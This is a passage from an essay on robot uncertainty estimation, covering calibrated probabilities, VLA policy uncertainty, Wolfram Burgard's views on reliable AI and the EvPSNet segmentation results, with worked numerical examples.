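| 50 cm | 10.2 m | 41 cm |

An accurate map is therefore no evidence that its error model is calibrated. A team can get excellent maps while assuming errors five times too small, and discover the problem only when another program relies on the stated uncertainty. In this example, the measurements disagree by 60 centimetres, or about 3.5 standard deviations if each has an error of 10 centimetres, which is a sign that the error model may be wrong. After the shift to optimization, researchers kept the book's probabilistic models but gave up part of its case for carrying the whole distribution forward.

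### Learned perception and robot policies

Neural networks have since filled the gap that Wong noticed by recognizing objects well enough for robots to attach descriptions to the things on their maps. But a fluent description can be wrong. According to a November 2026 summary on MIT News, researchers at MIT built a system that compares several descriptions of the same object from different viewpoints. Combining repeated observations in this way is close to the book's approach, and it carries the same risk that the observations share the same errors.

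End-to-end policies are a more serious challenge, because they do not use most of what the book teaches. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, learns from human demonstrations to take camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction in words, and produce the next few movements. Nobody writes a motion model or a measurement model for it, and it does not need to maintain an explicit belief about the state. In this respect it resembles the behavior-based robots of the 1980s, but it is trained instead of following hand-written rules, and it can handle far more complicated tasks.

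Without a measure of their uncertainty, these policies tend to carry out erratic actions with confidence in situations unlike their training, instead of stopping or asking for help, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026). Ralf Römer, a doctoral student at the Technical University of Munich, gave a talk in Freiburg, *Uncertainty-Driven Safe Continual Improvement of Generative Robot Policies* (2026), in which he proposed "uncertainty awareness" as the common answer to keeping such robots safe and choosing what to teach them next.

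In November 2026 TUM presented a robot from this group that stops when it is unsure and waits for a person to show it the movement. According to the press release, *"Self-reflective" robot recognizes its limitations* (2026), the method reduces the necessary training by up to 20%. The release does not explain how the robot measures its uncertainty. The Dutch news site WATTBA identifies the system as CLARE.

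The published *CLARE* method (Römer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stores new skills in adapters, which are small additions to the network. Each adapter has at least one companion network that has learned to reproduce the internal signals typical of a task. The robot activates the adapter whose companion makes the smallest error, without using explicit probabilities. This is another argmax, so an adapter is always selected even if all of them fit badly, and the method therefore can't fully explain why a robot stops.

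The group's other papers suggest two explanations that are more likely. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) raise an alarm when, over a short period, the camera images look unfamiliar and the policy's proposed movements are also widely scattered. They set the thresholds by recording successful runs and choosing limits that such runs would rarely exceed. If later successful runs resemble the recorded ones, this guarantees that false alarms will be rare, which a hand-tuned Bayes filter can't do. The guarantee doesn't cover missed failures, because estimating what share of failures the alarm will catch requires examples of them.

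The scatter of the movements is an imperfect signal because a robot may have several good ways to do the same thing. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes this scatter as mainly a measure of variety in the policy's own predictions. In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a separately trained uncertainty predictor worked better than the entropy of the policy's actions.

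The June 2026 paper by Römer, Seeliger and colleagues deals with this by training several copies of the policy and measuring how far they disagree. It fits the press release best, because the researchers also use the result to decide which situations to demonstrate next. They start from an explicitly Bayesian formula:

$$p(x \mid y, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(x \mid y, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\theta$$

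Here $x$ is a sequence of movements, $y$ is what the robot observes, $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The formula averages over all the networks that the data might support, and the copies serve as a small sample of them. The researchers then take the entropy of the averaged distribution and subtract the average entropy of the individual networks:

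$$I = H[p(x \mid y, \mathcal{D})] - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H[p(x \mid y, \theta)]\big]$$

Suppose two copies have to steer a robot arm around a cup. If both give left and right a probability of one half, the average and each copy have an entropy of 1 bit, so $I$ is 0 and either direction works. If one copy gives left a probability of 1 and the other gives right a probability of 1, the average is the same, but each copy has an entropy of 0, so $I$ is 1 bit. In that case, the training data don't determine which way to go, and the robot should ask for help.

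These policies build a movement gradually from random noise, and calculating its exact probability would take too long. Römer and colleagues therefore compare the directions in which the copies push the same partly formed movement. This method's accuracy at detecting failures was 8 percentage points higher than that of existing methods. When they used it to choose demonstrations for three real tasks, the average success rate rose from 39% to 47% with the same number of demonstrations, which is a useful gain, although the robot still failed more than half the time.

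If the Munich robot does use this method, it relies on explicit probabilities, but they concern the network's weights and the robot's movements. In *Probabilistic Robotics*, a belief concerns the state of the world. The difference matters in the corridor with three identical doors, where well-trained copies of a policy may all detect a door in the camera image and give the same three actions as possibly right. The subtraction removes this uncertainty because more training data would not reduce it, but the robot could reduce it by driving on to the next door.

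## Burgard's later arguments about reliable AI

Burgard has often spoken publicly about making learning robots reliable, but he has only sometimes connected the subject to *Probabilistic Robotics*. He did so directly in the abstract of a keynote lecture, *Probabilistic and Deep Learning Approaches for Robot Navigation and Autonomous Driving* (Burgard, 2021). The abstract starts from imperfect sensors and motors, as the book does, and Burgard hoped that extending the probabilistic approach with machine learning would lead to robust robots for everyday life.

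### Accuracy and field tests

Burgard's best-known example, a warehouse robot, does not draw on the book. In an interview with Scherger (2019), in *At the Top Level*, he said that the robot must not send the wrong item in 10% of cases, and that reaching a success rate of 99.99% would take massive quantities of data. In December 2021 he wrote in *Train robots in the real world*, a short essay for the AI newsletter The Batch, that even if the robot classifies objects with 99.9% accuracy, one customer in 1,000 will receive the wrong item. That figure assumes one item per customer. With ten items in each order and independent errors, about one order in 100 would contain a mistake.

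Burgard's remedy was better training. Benchmark datasets define tasks more narrowly than real applications do, and simulations and laboratories are much simpler than the world outside. He wanted roboticists to train physical robots on practical tasks and to let thousands of robots share their perceptions, actions and outcomes, which he called fleet learning. He admitted that nobody yet knew how to do this.

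A reader of *Probabilistic Robotics* might add another remedy: having the robot pass doubtful items to a person. Suppose the robot has low confidence in 1% of items, and these include 90% of its mistakes. If a person checks those items and corrects every mistake, the error rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, which corresponds to the 99.99% Burgard mentioned in 2019. But this works only if the robot has low confidence in the items it gets wrong, and the essay does not discuss uncertainty.

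"Artificial Intelligence", Burgard's opening chapter for *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2022), cites the book only for localization and SLAM, not in its argument about safety. Burgard explains that a learning system is hard to verify because people find it hard to interpret what it has learned. Proving its safety analytically is often impossible, so developers have to rely on statistics and, for self-driving cars, on extensive field tests.

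Field tests become very long when failures are rare. To show with 95% confidence that a car causes fewer than one fatal accident per 100 million kilometres, a company would have to drive it about 300 million kilometres without one. Fleet learning adds to the difficulty, because every update changes the tested system. In the chapter, Burgard also asks how anyone can guarantee, with fleet learning, that users don't teach a robot inappropriate or dangerous behaviour, and he leaves the question open. The other robots in the fleet could learn the same behaviour, a risk he had not mentioned in The Batch.

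He also co-wrote the handbook's introduction with the legal scholar Silja Voeneky, the neurologist Philipp Kellmeyer and the philosopher Oliver Mueller. They warn that AI can spread biases, undermine political deliberation and lead to autonomous weapons, and they see an "urgent need for responsible governance". They summarize several proposals for regulation, but these come from the individual chapters.

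In an interview for the industrial supplier Schaeffler, *A world of work with mixed robo-human teams* (Steinke, 2022), Burgard said people's fear of robots was understandable, because nobody knows exactly how an innovation will change their life. He thought films made the fear worse by rarely casting robots as the good guys. He said a robot should be able to judge whether it is allowed to do something, and he called learning rules and social norms a major challenge. He also expected that people would always want to keep some tasks from AI, such as the administration of justice. He gave no reason, but the word "want" suggests that people would keep these tasks from AI even if it became more accurate.

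Burgard does not discuss superhuman AI or support a specific law in any of these essays, interviews or talks. In October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, he did tell Steinke, when discussing whether people would still have work, that he saw no way for robots to match human intuition and creativity, even in the very distant future.

### Calibration and the argmax

In March 2023 Burgard applied the book's ideas to neural networks in his slides for a talk in Nuremberg, *Probabilistic and Deep Learning Techniques for Autonomous Navigation and Automated Driving* (Burgard, 2023). One slide, headed "Probabilistic Robotics", describes perception as estimating the state and action as optimizing utility. He concluded that deep learning was taking over more and more tasks but that probabilistic state estimation still mattered, and that combining them would require networks with properly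 calibrated likelihoods. He added that there were still no good systems without an argmax somewhere in their software.

An example with invented numbers shows why calibration matters as soon as the argmax is gone. A car's classifier sees something on the road and gives a probability of 90% to a bag and 10% to a child. Braking costs 1, driving over a bag costs nothing, and hitting a child costs 1,000. If the classifier passes on only its top label, "bag", the car drives on. With the full distribution, the car can compare the expected costs:

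| Probability of a child | Expected cost of driving on | Cost of braking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 1 | Brake |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1 | Either |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 1 | Drive on |

As in the door example, the top label stays the same throughout. But the full distribution helps only if its probabilities are accurate. If the classifier assigns a probability of 10% when the true chance is 0.01%, the car brakes unnecessarily, and if it makes the opposite mistake, the car takes a serious risk.

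Burgard's own examples show how common the argmax is. In the handbook chapter, Burgard writes that a robot with a distribution over its position can base its navigation decisions on the most likely position. The Nuremberg slides include graph-based mapping, whose result is also an argmax. They also describe an experiment in which an image model names three objects in a room and a language model then suggests what kind of room it is. The language model receives a sentence containing the objects' names, but not the image model's confidence in each.

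### Uncertainty in what a car sees

The Nuremberg slides also show his group's work on this problem. Panoptic segmentation assigns every pixel of an image to a class, such as road or car, and separates individual objects of the same class. *Uncertainty-aware Panoptic Segmentation* (Sirohi, Marvi et al., 2022), which Burgard co-wrote with three others, presents EvPSNet, a network that also gives an uncertainty for each pixel.

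Most classifiers convert their outputs directly into probabilities. EvPSNet instead estimates how much evidence supports each class. If $\alpha_c$ is 1 plus the evidence for class $c$, and $C$ is the number of classes, then

$$p_c = \frac{\alpha_c}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{C}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_{c=1}^{C} \alpha_c$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of the class and $u$ is the uncertainty. Suppose there are only two classes, bag and child. Evidence of 8 for a bag and 0 for a child gives probabilities of 90% and 10% and an uncertainty of 0.2. Evidence of 89 and 9 gives the same probabilities but an uncertainty of only 0.02. In principle, the network can thus distinguish an object it knows little about from one that it knows to be ambiguous. It does this in a single pass, whereas methods that run several networks, or one network several times, may be too slow for a car.

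Sirohi and colleagues trained EvPSNet on Cityscapes, a collection of street images, and tested it on 500 other images from the same collection. They also tested it, without further training, on images of Indian traffic. They compared it with EfficientPS, the network it builds on, and with a version of EfficientPS that uses temperature scaling, a correction that divides the outputs by one fitted number. The table gives two measures of calibration error, for which lower is better. The standard measure compares the probability of the top label with how often that label is right. The group's own measure uses $1-u$ as the confidence and averages the error over whole segments, such as a car or a stretch of road.

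| Test | EfficientPS | With temperature scaling | EvPSNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, standard measure | 12.3% | 4.5% | 5.3% |
| Cityscapes, group's measure | 25.9% | 24.2% | 19.3% |
| Indian traffic, standard measure | 19.7% | 11.5% | 5.7% |
| Indian traffic, group's measure | 40.0% | 35.7% | 33.0% |

On familiar streets, the simple correction did slightly better than EvPSNet by the standard measure. EvPSNet's advantage is clearer on the Indian images, where its error by that measure hardly rose while the corrected network's more than doubled. This test is more important, since a car most needs reliable uncertainty estimates in places unlike its training data. But by the group's own measure, EvPSNet's error also rose sharply on these images. Adding uncertainty estimates did not reduce segmentation quality, which was 63.7% on Cityscapes, against 63.0% for EfficientPS.

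The group's measure has a weakness, because low evidence is not the same as a high chance of error. In the example with evidence of 89 and 9, $1-u$ is 0.98, but if the probabilities are correct, the label "bag" is right only 90% of the time. A network with perfect probabilities could therefore get a bad score. Sirohi and colleagues tuned EvPSNet to bring $1-u$ closer to its accuracy. The originators of the evidence method recommended a penalty for misleading evidence with a final weight of 1, but this made EvPSNet underconfident, so the group reduced the weight to 0.06.

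Neither measure would settle the case of the bag and the child. The decision in that case changes at a probability of 0.1%, and an average error of several percentage points is too coarse to show whether a network's estimates of such small probabilities are accurate. Both measures also evaluate only the network's confidence in the label it chose, not the probability it gave to a child.

EvPSNet also keeps the argmax. Its last stage picks the most probable label for each pixel and keeps that label's uncertainty. A planner that receives "bag, uncertainty 0.2" can be more cautious, but it can't calculate the expected cost of driving on, because the output doesn't indicate whether the alternative is a child or a shadow.

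The group later used these uncertainties for localization and mapping. *uPLAM* (Sirohi, Büscher and Burgard, 2024) located a car with a filter of 100 particles. For each particle, the program compared the camera and laser scanner detections with a map, giving less weight to parts of the scene where the network was unsure. On a drive of 2.7 kilometres with simulated errors in the car's motion data, the average position error fell from 50 to 18 centimetres. A formula that made good matches count for more reduced the error by 22 centimetres, including the network's uncertainty reduced it by a further 8, and using traffic signs and lights reduced it by the last 2. The group chose the strength of the formula by trying five values, so the weights are tuned scores, not the calibrated likelihoods that Burgard had called for.

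Sirohi and colleagues compared two ways of merging many images into one map. The maps were almost equally accurate, with an average overlap of 54.6% and 54.1% with a map labelled by hand, but their calibration errors were 3% and 37%. The overconfident method adds up the evidence from successive images as if they were independent, like the robot that takes five pictures of the same door. The group's method averages the evidence, so seeing the same spot again doesn't make the program more confident, even when the views are independent and its confidence should rise. Part of the gap in calibration may come from the networks, because the group trained a different one for each method.

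Other researchers have since used similar methods to detect objects that a network has never learned to name. Mohan, Hindel and colleagues (2025), at Freiburg and the engineering company Bosch, did this for laser scans in *Open-Set LiDAR Panoptic Segmentation Guided by Uncertainty-Aware Learning*. Their program marks a point as unknown if its uncertainty is well above average. It uses uncertainty only to rank points, so it doesn't need calibrated probabilities. They trained it with examples labelled as unknown. In *Prior2Former*, Schmidt, Körner and colleagues (2025) trained a network for camera images without such examples, since no set of them can cover everything a car might meet. Burgard is not an author of either paper.

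An independent study, Smith and Ferrie's *U-SEG* (2026), gives reason for caution about the whole field. It compared 39 ways of running a segmentation network, most of which combine several predictions to estimate uncertainty, but did not test evidence-based networks like EvPSNet. No combination of dataset and network gave a repeatable improvement over a single ordinary prediction. Some methods improved calibration by more than 10%, but in panoptic segmentation several were worse than the ordinary prediction at identifying images with mistakes. Smith and Ferrie concluded that the problem of helping real-world systems with uncertainty estimates "seems far from solved". They also rejected the Freiburg group's calibration measure because it first has to match predicted segments with true ones, which they think biases the result.

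A robot's planning software can at least avoid relying on the top label alone. *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (2026) describes a planner that puts an image model's probabilities directly into its belief. As the model's uncertainty rises, the planner moves these probabilities closer to an even distribution, and above 0.5 it ignores the image. This is close to what Burgard found missing in 2023, although it still depends on a good estimate of the model's uncertainty.

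### Foundation models and explanations

In an August 2024 interview, Burgard gave his clearest statement that the concern with uncertainty in *Probabilistic Robotics* still applies to current AI. When a journalist asked about the book's view of uncertainty, he replied that even the most advanced foundation models, large models trained on broad data and used for many tasks, can't entirely prevent failures, so it is crucial to measure uncertainty continuously. *Interview with Roboticist Wolfram Burgard* (Tian, 2024) also records his remark that people are bad at this themselves and often drive too fast in bad weather.

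In the same interview, he said that foundation models could let robots perform tasks without relying entirely on traditional probabilistic theory. This is consistent with his answer about uncertainty, because a robot can measure its uncertainty without a Bayes filter, as the Munich researchers showed. Burgard also told Tian that the main challenge was to combine the old and new methods into a coherent system, much as he had said in Nuremberg.

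His remarks on explanation are harder to reconcile with his earlier views. He said that a robot that performs better than a person might not need to explain its actions. He pointed out that people often explain their own actions inaccurately, and that a model's explanation might be just a story it generated. Yet in 2022 he had told Steinke that people would accept intelligent robots only if they became easier to understand. In the handbook, he had written that explainable behaviour is in high demand where a mistake could seriously harm someone.

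A good argument for his later position is that field tests can show that a robot is safer than a person even if nobody can explain its decisions, whereas a plausible story about a decision is no evidence of safety. But good average performance doesn't show in which situations a robot fails. Measuring uncertainty continuously could help identify those situations while the robot is working, and a reliable explanation could help engineers find the cause after an accident. A robot that gives no explanations therefore has a greater need for well-calibrated uncertainty, and the results on segmentation show how difficult that is to achieve.

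Burgard also suggested that language models might judge with 90% accuracy or more whether an action would harm a person, and called this a step forward. By the standard of his warehouse example, 90% is very low. He said the problem was not yet solved, so he was probably describing progress, not proposing to rely on such a model.

### Shared data and home robots

Burgard returned to Beijing in August 2026 to speak about robots in the home. A Chinese transcript of the talk is available as *The Silent Supermarket* (Yang, 2026). He argued that models trained on text and images are not enough for robots, which also need a sense of touch. A robot that packs groceries must grip fragile objects without breaking them and must not put an apple underneath a can. He described models that predict what an object will feel like before the robot touches it. He thinks it will take several more years to build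 robots that succeed in homes and workplaces.

He also called for an "internet of robots" that would collect data from machines worldwide and use it to improve a shared model. This is a larger version of the fleet learning in his 2021 essay, and he still described it as something yet to be built. He added that robots might need a new model overnight instead of every few months, and called this a big challenge.

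Yang's transcript doesn't mention probability, calibration or measuring uncertainty, but the talk was short and on a different subject, so this doesn't show that Burgard has changed his mind. The plan does make his question from 2022 more urgent, because one robot's dangerous habit could spread through a shared model to all the others by the next morning. The plan also conflicts with his view that safety has to rest on field tests. No company can drive 300 million kilometres in a night, so it would need a way to carry evidence over from one version of the model to the next.
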